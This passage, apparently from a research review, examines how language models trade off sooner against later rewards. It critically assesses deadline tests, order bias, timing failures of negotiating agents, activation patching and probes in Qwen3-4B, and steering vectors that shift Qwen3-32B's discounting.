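With deadlines of 20 and 50 years, the smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, fell back on list order, as they had with no deadline. The researchers see this as a cutoff failing outside its range, but a simple cutoff would not fail there, since 20 and 50 are both more than 10. Both payments arrive in time at those deadlines, so a model that reasoned correctly about deadlines but had no firm preference between the payments would behave the same way.

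This explanation also doesn't account for the smaller models' choices when the deadline is exactly 10 years. Both payments still arrive in time, but these models took the larger sum almost every time. They may have matched the words "10 years" in the deadline to the same words in the offer.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have to move the later payment. The table shows what three rules predict.

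| Later payment arrives in | Deadline | Cutoff at 10 years | Comparing the dates with the deadline | Choosing the date closest to the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 years | 5 years | $20,000 | Larger sum | Larger sum |
| 15 years | 12 years | Larger sum | $20,000 | Larger sum |

The first row is from the original test, and all three rules give the same answer for it. Only a model that compares the dates with the deadline gets both of the other rows right. The original test had no deadlines between 5 and 10 years, so any cutoff could lie anywhere in that gap. Testing deadlines of 7 and 9 years, with the later payment still at 10, would help locate it. A deadline of 11 years would check for word-matching, because both payments would arrive in time but neither offer contains the number 11.

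### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

A model's choices can change too easily or too little. A model giving advice should recommend the earlier payment to someone whose rent is due, but the order in which she lists her options should not affect its recommendation.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how much prompts can change a model's time preferences. They gave several models tradeoffs between sooner and later options, with either a future-oriented or a present-oriented prompt, and called the difference in time preference between the two prompts the Manipulability of Time Orientation. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for.

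A high score on this measure is good if it results from a user asking for a long-term outlook, but bad if it results from a stray phrase in a web page. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing how much a model's choices change with an instruction and with something irrelevant, such as list order. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would do badly on this comparison at the 2-year deadline, since reversing the list reversed every choice.

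The descriptions in the deadline test fall between these cases. Most models respected the deadline more often when the decision was presented as a committee's or when they were asked to consider the tradeoff, and less often when it was called a personal choice. A committee and an individual might reasonably differ in patience, but neither can use money that arrives after the deadline.

The language of a question can also change the answer. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) compared GPT's choices in languages that require speakers to mark the future, as English does with "will", with its choices in languages that often allow the present tense instead. On the paper's own scale, the 95 per cent interval for the discount rate was 1.948 to 2.210 in the first group and 1.715 to 1.948 in the second. The midpoints differ by about 14 per cent, much less than the sevenfold gap between the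 two measurements of Qwen3-4B. But a bank offering the same assistant in several languages would probably not expect any difference.

### When the deadline passes during the task

In all these tests, the prompt states how long each delay is. An agent carrying out a task also has to notice that time is passing. If it doesn't, it can miss a deadline that it would have respected in a test.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. When the agents learned the time limit only at the start, pairs running on GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also showed the seconds remaining, they reached one in 97 of 300. The first offers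 were about equally good in both conditions, but agents that saw the countdown were much more likely to accept one.

The same model reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time. Its messages in the timed negotiations averaged about 90 words, or 36 seconds. Five such messages take about three minutes, so even the shortest time limit was long enough for a deal.

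Agents that had held out for better terms until time ran out made more deals when given a countdown. A countdown gives an agent information about time and shouldn't change how it values a later reward, so holding out may not mean the agents were too patient. The countdown also seems to work partly by urging them to act, since repeating "act with urgency" at every message, with no numbers, led to even more deals than the countdown did. Repeating the original time limit helped much less. In a later batch of tests, the deal rate was 2.3 per cent without reminders, 6.7 per cent with the limit repeated and 23 per cent with the countdown.

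Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to work out the remaining time themselves. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent with the countdown. The instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did and slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of ten model configurations. Some of the others reached almost no deals in either condition, so we can't judge their sense of time from these results. The researchers did not test people under the same conditions, and people who hear a time limit once may also lose track of it.

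Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, compared models with people on a different decision: when a user asks about something the agent has already looked up, the agent can repeat its earlier answer or check again. A stock price needs checking again after a few minutes, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

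The test covered 18 models and was scored so that guessing would give 50 per cent. Without timestamps on the messages, the best model scored just above 55 per cent, as one would expect when the elapsed time is missing. With timestamps, no model scored above 65 per cent. Most models checked more often once they had timestamps, whether or not people thought it necessary. They also checked more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of messages as a substitute for elapsed time. Fewer than 4 per cent of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

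A general reminder about elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3, and further training on such cases produced large gains in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The weakness is therefore partly due to training, and models newer than those in these two studies may have less of it. A missed deadline is poor evidence about an agent's time preference until developers have tested the agent for this weakness.

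### Is there any preference to measure?

A sceptic could say that all these tests look for a preference that doesn't exist. A language model learns to continue human text. If someone asks it to choose between $50 today and $100 in 90 days, it writes what a person in that situation might write, and it gets no money either way. A discount rate calculated from its answers then describes the character it is writing, which changes with the prompt.

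Much of the evidence fits this objection. Even the default role in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire was a person with a job and an income, so the k of 0.0025 describes how Qwen3-4B plays that person. When Qwen3-8B played the heroin user and reasoned in writing, it chose to wait on 22 of 27 items and explained that waiting would help with recovery. Real heroin users in treatment were less willing to wait than other people, so the model seems to have followed a familiar story about recovery rather than how these patients behave.

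*The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) found a similar exaggeration in judgements of how long things last. It gave people and models short stories based on five known illusions, such as emotional events seeming longer. The models showed every illusion that the people showed, but more strongly, and more consistently gave the answers that the scientific literature predicts.

A model can also state the objection explicitly. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. It wrote that "as an AI, I don't have personal preferences", considered what the user expected, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was $30. The same model followed expected values closely when it chose between gambles and sure payments. The word "prefer" may have led it to reason about itself when the researchers wanted a choice.

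A time preference, as researchers define it here, doesn't require feelings or a stake in the outcome. If an agent postpones a roof repair because it is playing a cautious manager, the roof still leaks. The model must also compute the character's choice from the amounts and delays, or from something else in the prompt, and researchers can look for that computation whether or not they call the result a simulation.

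If we accept this reply, we can no longer say that a model has one k for every role. For a deployed agent, the choices that matter are those the model makes in the role its developers gave it. Mazyaki and colleagues report that the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation also took a future-oriented view when deciding as an AI. So the assistant, which is the role most users meet, may also be a character with a time preference.

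GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve can't show whether the model has stable preferences or is imitating people, since people's choices often follow such a curve and a good imitation would too. Order bias is a problem for both explanations, because a model that picks whichever payment is listed first has no stable preference between the two and isn't imitating a person well.

Researchers could test how much the model itself contributes by giving it many roles for which human discount rates (k) are known. If the model only simulates, its k should match the human rate in each role. If it also makes every role more patient, its k should fall below the human rate by a similar proportion in each. The questionnaire results show this second pattern. Qwen3-4B's k was about a fifth of the human rate in the default role and a sixth as a heroin user, and Qwen3-8B's was an eighth and a tenth. But these figures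 cover only two roles and come from a questionnaire that a model could answer without considering the delays. A better test would search for the switch points in both orders, give people the same questions, and include the model's ordinary role as an assistant.

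## Where in a model is the choice between sooner and later made?

In roughly layers 20 to 24 of its 36 layers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 moves the information that settles a choice between two payments to the position where it writes its answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found this by copying activations between prompts, and the attention part of layer 24 had the largest effect of any single component. They also claim more broadly that layers 17 to 35 contain a mechanism for time preference. The evidence for this is weaker, because the same layers may carry the answer to any question.

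The researchers chose this model partly because it answers without written reasoning, which let them line up two prompts position by position, and because it is small enough for them to run most of the experiments on a laptop. But because of its order bias at deadlines of 1 to 5 years, on some prompts they may have traced a choice between positions in a list rather than between sooner and later.

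### The prompts

| Type of prompt | Example | Number | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B questions | Should an organisation focus on firefighting and troubleshooting, or on culture-building and developing its capabilities? | 500 with time words, 500 without | Probes, gradient attribution |
| Investment choices | $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years, with or without a deadline | 4,588 | Patching, gradient attribution, the arrangement of time spans |
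| Classification | Is cooking a warm dinner for the family a short-term or a long-term goal? | 160 pairs | Patching |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the A/B questions and labelled the answers as short-term or long-term. It and Gemini 3 Flash then scored each question for problems such as uneven length or tone, and the researchers revised or dropped those with low scores. They acknowledge that nobody checked the labels against human judgement. "Culture-building", for example, is long-term mainly because managers describe it that way, since a team could start on it immediately. A signal that separates the two kinds of answer might therefore track strategic-sounding language.

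The investment prompts give specific amounts and dates, so their labels are more reliable. But the possible delays ran from 1 day to 20 years for the "short-term" option and from 1 to 100 years for the "long-term" one, so the option labelled short-term may have paid out last in a small share of prompts. The researchers noticed no effect from this. A more important limit is that every preference they studied by patching was about household investments. We can't tell from the results whether the same layers matter when a model chooses between treatments for an illness, or between fixing a bug and rebuilding the module.

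### Following one deadline through the network

The clearest experiment compares two versions of the household prompt, only one of which includes a 24-token passage setting an 8-month deadline. The model chooses the $20,000 in 6 months with the deadline and the $500,000 in 10 years without it. Any difference inside the model must therefore start from those 24 tokens.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position before the answer from the prompt with the deadline into the prompt without one. Copying it at layer 20 restored about a tenth of the difference between the two prompts' scores, and copying it at layer 24 restored nearly all of it. The deadline's effect on the answer therefore reached that position mostly between layers 20 and 24.

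They then held the layer fixed and tried one position at a time. Replacing the activations around the words "time horizon: 8 months" disrupted the choice of the $20,000 most effectively. Replacing those around the start of the model's answer, about 30 tokens later, restored that choice most effectively. The outputs of attention mattered almost only near the start of the answer. These results fit a simple account in which information about the deadline stays at its position in the prompt until attention moves it to where the model answers.

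Halfway through the switch from one payment to the other, at layers 22 and 23, the copying also made the model as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. Before the switch, the model gave almost all the probability to a single answer, and afterwards it was nearly as certain again. The researchers interpret the peak in uncertainty as the point where the model has dropped one answer but not yet settled on the other. But a model split evenly between "a" and "b" would be choosing between only two tokens. The patch must also have raised the chances of other tokens, which suggests that it put the network into a state it would not normally enter.

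The paper gives conflicting figures for where the effect begins. In one place, recovery for this pair jumps from 5 to 50 per cent between layers 18 and 19, but in the detailed account it is still about 10 per cent at layer 20. This matters because the researchers treat layer 19 as the start of the computation and use that starting point to explain why steering works best from there onwards.

### The same test on 71 pairs

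One pair of prompts could be unusual, so the researchers repeated the patching on 71 pairs. They selected pairs of investment prompts whose two members lined up properly and produced clearly different scores. For each pair, they replaced the attention output and the MLP output of every layer, in both directions.

Disrupting attention at layer 24 removed about 56 per cent of the difference between the prompts, and no other component removed more than half. Attention at layer 21 ranked second, with a score of about 0.31, followed by the MLPs at layers 35 and 31, with about 0.27 and 0.24. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe these four as clearly separated from the rest, but attention at layer 30, which ranked fifth, had about half the effect of layer 24, so the ranking falls off gradually.

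Restoring attention at layer 24 had a much smaller effect than disrupting it. The paper reports a gap of 0.39 between the two effects, which implies that restoring attention recovered only about 17 per cent of the difference. The researchers call this gap redundancy, but redundant components show the opposite pattern, as in the earlier example of two attention heads. Attention at layer 24 is more likely to be one of several components whose outputs the later layers need together.

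The combined effect was easier to locate. When the researchers copied the whole residual stream at the last position before the answer, recovery rose steeply from layer 19 and was almost complete by layer 24. The additions from layers 21 to 24 had the largest effect, although it varied a lot from pair to pair.

It is still unclear what attention at layer 24 carries. The researchers measured the score for one option minus the score for the other, so a component that carried "answer a" would look the same as one that carried "take the sooner payment". They controlled for the order of the options in the A/B questions but describe no such control for the 71 pairs, which is a serious gap for a model with this much order bias. They could fill it by copying layer 24's output into a prompt that lists the payments in the opposite order.

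### How closely the methods agree

The case for layers 17 to 35 rests on agreement between five analyses. The table shows the layers that each one picked out.

| Analysis | Attention | MLPs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on A/B questions | Not tested | Not tested | Best at 26 |
| Gradient attribution on A/B questions | 24 for short-term answers, 22 for long-term ones | 34 and 35 | Not reported |
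| Gradient attribution on investment choices | 20 to 24 | 31 | 17 to 22 |
| Patching on investment choices | 24 and 21 | 35 and 31 | Rises over 19 to 24 |
| Patching on classification | 24, 26, 30 and 18 | 18, 8 to 11, and 27 | Rises over 20 to 27 |

Layers 17 to 35 make up 19 of the model's 36 layers, so finding most of the results there is not very informative. A model has to assemble its answer somewhere in the later layers, whatever the question. The agreement on layer 24 is more specific and much harder to attribute to chance. However, the analyses are not fully independent. Two of them use the same investment prompts, and gradient attribution approximates patching, so those two should agree if both work.

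Gradient attribution on the A/B questions has another problem. It compares each question with a version in which the two labels are swapped but the text of the options stays in the same order. The components that score highly help connect a letter to an option, which a model needs to do for any multiple-choice question. The researchers repeated the analysis with seven styles of label and both orders of the options, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the letter A. But they would need to run it on questions that don't involve time, such as which of two animals is heavier, to find out whether layer 24 has any special role in choices between sooner and later.

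The attribution scores were also spread across many components. None had even 1 per cent of the total, and no natural cutoff separated the important ones from the rest. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave open whether the computation really is that dispersed or the method makes it look so.

The classification experiment shows that layer 24 is involved in more than choices between payments. The experiment uses pairs of goals, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family and becoming a top chef in the city, and the model has to say whether each is short-term or long-term. Copying layer 24's attention output at the final token restored about 31 per cent of the difference when "short" was the right answer. Because the model answers with the words "short" and "long", layer 24's role can't be limited to processing option letters.

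This result has two possible explanations. Layer 24 might hold information about time that the model uses both to value payments and to classify goals, or it might carry whatever answer the model is about to give. The researchers say their experiment can't distinguish between them. The prompts also mix time with ambition, since 46 per cent of the pairs contrast an everyday activity with a career or the mastery of a skill, as the dinner and the top chef do. The MLPs at layers 8 to 11 and 18, which matter for classification but not for the investment choices, may help work out what kind of goal the sentence describes.

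The same layers also contain information about whether a calculation has gone wrong. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model 1,250 multi-step maths calculations, some with deliberate mistakes, and trained probes to tell whether there had been an error so far. The probes were right about 93 to 95 per cent of the time from layer 19 to layer 31. The direction they used was unrelated to the one that separated short-term from long-term answers, so the two sets of probes were not picking up the same signal. But because these layers contain both kinds of information, finding information about time there is no evidence that they specialise in it. The error probes were already 90 per cent accurate at layer 10, well before the region that supposedly handles such information.

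### What the 99.2 per cent probe measures

A probe at layer 26 identified with 99.2 per cent accuracy whether a text contained the short-term or the long-term answer to a question. To train it, Rios-Sialer and colleagues joined each question to one of its two answers, ran the text through the model, and recorded the residual stream at the answer's last token. The model never had to choose between the answers, so the probe's accuracy measures how easily the two kinds of answer can be told apart, not how well the probe predicts the model's choices.

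The researchers used 300 of the questions without time words and kept a fifth of them for testing. Those 60 questions had two answers each, making 120 texts, so 99.2 per cent accuracy means one mistake. Accuracy was already above 95 per cent at about layer 17, or at most five mistakes. The difference between layers 17 and 26 is therefore only a few test answers, and the researchers picked layer 26 because it did best on those same answers. With another 60 questions, the best layer could easily have been 22 or 30.

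The probe was about 80 per cent accurate at layer 0, which suggests that much of the distinction lies in the words themselves, such as "troubleshooting" and "development", even though the researchers had excluded explicit references to time. This accuracy also contradicts the paper's statement that all its methods found no signal in roughly the first 15 layers.

The later rise from 80 to 99 per cent could mean that the model works out what each answer implies about the future, or that it rearranges the same verbal cues into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. A word-counting baseline would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

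Their best evidence that the probe detects more than word cues is that it also worked on new questions. After training only on questions without time words, the probe at layer 26 was more than 95 per cent accurate on the 500 questions whose answers include them, such as "this quarter" and "20 years". It can't have learned those phrases from its training set. But at every layer, including the early ones, accuracy on these questions closely followed accuracy on the ones without time words. If simple cues from the first layers transfer too, successful transfer doesn't require an abstract idea of the future. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both sets, so they may also share its habits of style. People could write a harder test, with long-term answers that sound urgent and short-term answers that sound visionary.

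### From a time span to a choice

Researchers already had good reason to expect a language model to represent time spans in order. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that linear probes on the Llama-2 models could place historical figures, artworks and news headlines in time, and that some individual neurons reliably tracked when things happened. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single line through a model's activations recovers the year, using the years 1990 to 2024 in five languages and three date formats.

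Models can also represent quantities along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters it has counted on curved surfaces, which its attention heads twist as part of the calculation. That study connects the shape of a representation to how the model uses it, while most work on dates shows only that models encode when something happened. A model could correctly place 2050 after 2030 without tending to choose a payment in one year over the other.

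Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to trace the effect of a time span through a model to its choice. Each of their 4,588 investment prompts had either no deadline or one of 16, from one second to five centuries. They recorded activations at 15 layers and 16 places in each prompt, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of activations varies most. The method doesn't use labels, so if the deadlines fall in order along that line, the order didn't come from training a probe.

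The deadlines formed ordered groups, from seconds at one end to centuries at the other. At key positions, the main axis accounted for 44 to 71 per cent of the variation. The researchers describe the arrangement as curved, but they warn that this is a visual impression from two-dimensional pictures of a 2,560-dimensional space, and such pictures can distort shapes.

Some of the order could come from the names of the units. The 16 deadlines use eight units, so a model that grouped prompts by words such as "months", "years" and "decades", and had learned which units are longer, would put the deadlines nearly in order. The researchers could test this with equal spans in different units, such as 120 months, 10 years and 1 decade. If the model represents length, the three should lie close together.

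The researchers also report that the direction representing time is unstable. Short deadlines fell on the negative side of the line at the end of one part of the prompt and on the positive side at the end of another. This may be partly an effect of the method, because the researchers fitted a separate line for each position and layer using principal component analysis, in which the choice of positive side is arbitrary. They matched the sides between neighbouring positions and layers by correlation, which can go wrong. It would be safer to fit a line at one position and check whether it puts the deadlines in order at another.

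The choice seems to appear at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. The chat format always puts the same four tokens there: a marker that ends the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens a new message, and the word "assistant". These tokens are a good place to look because they never change, so any difference between prompts in the model's activations there must have come from earlier text through attention.

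At the first of the four tokens, the activations were ordered by deadline, but those for prompts that led to the sooner payment overlapped with those for prompts that led to the later one. The two groups moved apart over the next three tokens and were clearly separate at "assistant". Activations for prompts without a deadline started away from the rest and moved into line with them. Attention outputs between layers 13 and 24 changed direction sharply at the second token. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention in layers 18 to 24 converts a time span into a choice between two options as the model processes these tokens.

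One of their own results is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The two groups were already separate in the early layers at the token "assistant", and at layer 0 at the line break that follows it. Attention at layer 0 has access only to the words of the prompt, before any other layer has processed them, so it can't carry forward a decision made in layers 18 to 24 at an earlier token. The separation at layer 0 must therefore come from a surface feature of the prompt that happens to predict which payment the model will take.

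The deadline alone probably doesn't explain the separation between the two groups of prompts, because the choices overlapped at the first token even though the deadlines were in order there. The other possible explanations are the amounts, the delays, the order of the options and the length of the prompt. For example, if the model nearly always waits when the later sum is $100,000, a position that only encodes "100,000" will separate the two groups before the model has compared anything.

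To check this, the researchers could test whether the activations at "assistant" predict each choice better than those surface features do. They could also compare prompts that have the same features but lead to different choices. The study includes neither check. The researchers call the pictures descriptive and report no statistical test of how well the groups separate.

Patching would test this even more directly. If the decision passes through the four boundary tokens, replacing the activations at only those tokens should change the answer, and replacing activations at earlier tokens in the same layer should have much less effect. The single pair with the 8-month deadline offers some support, since the positions that best restored the choice were near the start of the answer. But one pair is not enough to show that the decision forms at the boundary rather than when the model writes "I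 choose".

### With and without a stated deadline

A model might use different components when a prompt sets a deadline than when it leaves the model to its default. To find out, Rios-Sialer and colleagues divided their 71 pairs. In 57 of them both prompts had a deadline, in 10 neither did, and the remaining 4 were mixed. (The paper introduces this comparison by saying that its earlier pairs all set a prompt with a deadline against one without, but by its own count only these 4 did.)

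Patching the MLPs strongly affected the pairs with deadlines. At the peak of this effect, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about four tokens, compared with 1.4 tokens for the pairs without deadlines. Patching attention had a single sharp effect at layers 21 and 22 for the pairs without deadlines, but its effect was spread over more layers for the pairs with deadlines. The researchers conclude that attention at about layers 21 to 24 is involved in both cases and that the MLPs mainly process the deadline. If so, the MLPs at layers 31 and 35 would be part only of how the model handles an instruction, not of its time preference.

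Ten pairs are very few for this conclusion, and the two groups differ in more than whether they state a deadline. The prompts in a pair with deadlines set different ones, whereas in a pair without deadlines the difference in scores has to come from something else, such as the amounts or the delays. The MLPs could therefore be responding to a change in the deadline, or responding less to changes in money than to changes in time. Researchers could separate these explanations by making the same change, such as raising the later sum from $30,000 to $100,000, once in a pair whose prompts share a deadline and once in a pair with no deadline.

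The uncertainty measure is also hard to interpret. For the pair with the 8-month deadline, uncertainty after patching was equivalent to four tokens, which means the patch shifted probability to words other than the two possible answers. A large rise in uncertainty might show that the MLPs are important for deadlines, or only that patching them between these prompts is more disruptive. The researchers also report that the probability of the short-term response collapsed when they disrupted the MLPs in pairs with deadlines and barely changed in the others. This is better evidence because it concerns the answer itself, but it comes from the same ten pairs.

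### Smaller and larger models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The versions have different numbers of layers, so the researchers compared layers by relative depth. Layer 24 of 36, for example, is two-thirds of the way through.

| What they patched | Where recovery was greatest | Size of the recovery |
|---|---|---|
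| Attention | 60 to 70 per cent of the way through | 0.86 to 0.92 in models up to 1.7 billion parameters, 0.18 to 0.30 in those from 4 to 14 billion |
| MLPs | No clear peak | Below 0.4 in every model |
| Residual stream | Half the effect by 65 to 70 per cent, all of it by 80 per cent | About 1 in every model |

The consistent depth is the firmest result, and it suggests that the layer 24 finding was not specific to one model. But all nine models come from the same family and share much of their design and training, so the result may not hold for Llama or Claude. It also doesn't show that this depth has anything to do with time, because the researchers didn't patch the nine models on another kind of question.

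The researchers interpret the fall in attention's peak as a sign that larger models spread the computation over more components. The smallest models may not support this comparison. The recovery score is a share of the original difference between the two prompts, so if a small model separates them by only 0.1 points, a meaningless shift of 0.09 counts as 90 per cent. The researchers warn that their scores are unstable for this reason in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which have the high peaks. They used the same prompts for every model and didn't report how far each model distinguished them. The peaks for the other sizes all lie between 0.18 and 0.30, so much of the evidence for a trend disappears without these two.

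The nine models include both versions of Qwen3-4B from the deadline test, and their curves were close in all three rows of the table. In the deadline test, however, the hybrid version leaned towards the later payment as the deadline grew, while the 2507 version followed list order. Two models can therefore form an answer at the same depth but use different rules to reach it. Knowing only that attention mattered most about two-thirds of the way through the model, a reader could not have predicted which version would change its choice when the payments swapped places.

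## Does changing the internal signal change the preference?

Adding a steering vector to a model's residual stream can make the model choose later rewards more often, and subtracting it can make the model choose sooner ones. Mráz and Shenk showed this in Qwen3-32B, where a vector built from written answers also changed how much money the model required in return for waiting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a similar effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It is less clear whether the vector changes the model's time preference or only its style, since long-term answers also tend to sound more abstract and strategic.

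### Choosing between written answers

Mráz and Shenk built their vector from 400 questions whose answers mentioned time explicitly. They subtracted the average activation for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones at seven of the model's 64 layers, from layer 24 to layer 48. While the model answered new questions with written reasoning turned off, they multiplied the vector by a strength between −128 and +128 and added it at one of these layers, at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote.

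The first test used 100 new questions of the same kind, with the two answers in random order. Without steering, the model chose the long-term answer 76.8 per cent of the time. Steering at layer 44 changed this to 93.1 per cent at +128 and 33.7 per cent at −128. The model already favoured long-term answers, which left more room to push it towards short-term ones.

The rise to 93.1 per cent may overstate the effect of positive steering, because it leaves out answers in which a program couldn't identify a choice. When Mráz and Shenk repeated the test with five randomly sampled answers per question, 12.2 per cent of answers were unclear in this way at +128, compared with 6.6 per cent without steering. If all the unclear answers at +128 were short-term choices, the long-term rate would be about 80 per cent, only slightly above the unsteered rate. The fall under negative steering doesn't have this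 problem, because only 2.4 per cent of those answers were unclear.

As a control, the researchers added a random vector of the same length at each layer, which never changed the rate of long-term choices by more than 5.6 points. They compare this with the 59.4-point gap between positive and negative steering at layer 44. A fairer comparison is with the steering vector's largest change from the unsteered rate, which was 43.1 points, about eight times the random vector's largest effect.

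The vector was less reliable on 300 questions without time words. The gap between positive and negative steering was 36.5 points at layer 44, but no more than 14.6 at any other layer. At layer 24 it was 4.6 points, and a random vector could move choices on these questions by up to 5.5 points.

### How large a reward makes the model wait

Mráz and Shenk then asked the model for advice on taking one sum now or another later. The immediate sum ranged from $30 to $800, the later sum was 1 to 100 times as large, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. None of these questions had contributed to the steering vector. The options contained only amounts and times, so the model couldn't choose based on strategic wording.

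They summarised the answers with an indifference multiplier, which is the indifference point divided by the sum available now. If a model is equally willing to take $100 today or $300 in a year, its multiplier for a one-year delay is 3.

The researchers tested only eight multiples of the immediate sum (1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100), so they estimated where the model switched between them. Suppose that for a one-year delay the model takes the money now when the later sum is up to twice as large, and waits when it is at least five times as large. The method places the switch midway between 2 and 5 on a logarithmic scale, at √(2 × 5), or about 3.16. If the model instead takes the money now in half of the questions that offer five times as much, the multiplier rises to about 4.7. A model that always waits gets a multiplier of 1, and one that never waits gets 100.

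The table gives the results at layer 40, averaged over the 12 delays.

| Strength | Indifference multiplier | Later sum needed to give up $100 now | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | $834 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | $267 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | $112 | 80.4% |

Random vectors affected these answers more than the written ones, but not in a consistent direction. Across the seven layers, the multiplier under negative steering was 4.55 to 14.46 times the multiplier under positive steering. With random vectors, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. The ratio of 0.39 means that one random vector changed the multiplier by a factor of about 2.6, so a large disturbance can alter these answers considerably even when it is unrelated to time. Mráz and Shenk used only one random vector per layer. More vectors would have given a better estimate of how far chance alone can move the result.

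At a delay of ten years, the multiplier under negative steering was more than 56 times the one under positive steering. The size of this ratio depends heavily on the choice of questions. Under negative steering the model never chose to wait, even for $10,000 instead of $100, so its multiplier was the maximum possible, 100. If the largest later sum had been only ten times the immediate one, the same behaviour would have given a ratio of less than 6.

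With positive steering, the model would wait ten years for somewhat less than $180 rather than take $100 now, a return of about 6 per cent a year. Accepting that return would be ordinary financial advice. With negative steering, the model turned down a return of about 58 per cent a year.

The effect was also largest at long delays, which is the best evidence that the vector changes time preference. Under hyperbolic discounting, the multiplier is 1 + kD, so raising k from 0.0016 to 0.016 would increase it from 6.8 to 59 for a ten-year delay, but only from 1.002 to 1.016 for a one-day delay. A vector that only made the model favour the word "now" should have had a large effect at short delays too.

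### The best layer for words was the worst for money

Mráz and Shenk's layer-by-layer results make it less likely that the vector controls a single general signal for time preference. The second and third columns show the gap between positive and negative steering on written answers. The multipliers come from the repeated runs with random sampling, where the unsteered multiplier was 3.22.

| Layer | Gap, with time words | Gap, without time words | Multiplier at −128 | Multiplier at +128 |
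|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 points | 4.6 points | 8.48 | 1.63 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 10.2 | 10.95 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 11.0 | 15.20 | 1.10 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 12.08 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 7.84 | 1.18 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 10.08 | 2.36 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 14.6 | 15.11 | 2.09 |

Steering at layer 44 had by far the largest effect on written answers but the smallest on choices about money, as measured by the ratio of the two multipliers (about 4.3, compared with 13.8 at layer 32). If steering changed the same time preference in both tasks, we would expect the same layers to work best in both. At layer 44, the vector may mostly affect which kind of written answer the model favours.

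Which layer has more effect also depends on the measure. Steering at layer 48 changed the relative probability of the long-term answer slightly more than steering at layer 44, but changed less than half as many choices. Mráz and Shenk don't claim any one layer is best, and they call their choice of layers exploratory.

### Reading a signal and changing it

Rios-Sialer and colleagues took their vector from the most accurate linear probe, at layer 26 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and added it at each layer from 19 to 27. It worked best at layers 19 to 22, and they conclude that the best layers for reading time preference differ from the best layers for changing it.

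They measured the effect as the log-probability of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term one. The average was 0.17 without steering and 1.39 in the best case, at layer 22 with a strength of 50. This increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. For a question with the average score and only two possible answers, the probability of the long-term one would rise from about 54 to 80 per cent.

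At a strength of 20, the score was 0.68 to 0.72 at layers 19 to 22, then fell to 0.56 at layer 23, 0.40 at layer 26 and 0.35 at layer 27. The score declines fairly steadily from layer 23 onward, though the researchers describe a sharp drop at that layer. They tested no layer before 19, so steering might work equally well or better there.

Layers 19 to 22 are good for both reading and steering. The probe was already more than 95 per cent accurate by layer 17, and its peak at layer 26 depended on a few test answers. The gap between reading and steering therefore needs explaining only after layer 22, where steering declines.

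One explanation is that a vector added at layer 26 may come too late, because in the patching experiments attention had already moved most of the information that determined the choice to the answer's position by layer 24. Another is that the residual stream often grows through a model's layers, so a vector of fixed length changes it proportionally less in later layers. In Qwen3-32B, the stream's average length rose from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by scaling the vector to the same fraction of the stream's length at every layer.

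The order was reversed in Qwen3-32B. Mráz and Shenk's direction distinguished the two kinds of answer best at layer 24, with 96 per cent accuracy, but changed written choices most at layer 44. So steering does not always work best before the layer where a probe is most accurate.

A probe can predict a model's preferences accurately but have little effect when used for steering. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes that predicted which tasks Gemma-3-27B preferred, even after a system prompt had changed its preferences. Steering with those probes had a weak but statistically significant effect.

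### Time preference or a strategic style?

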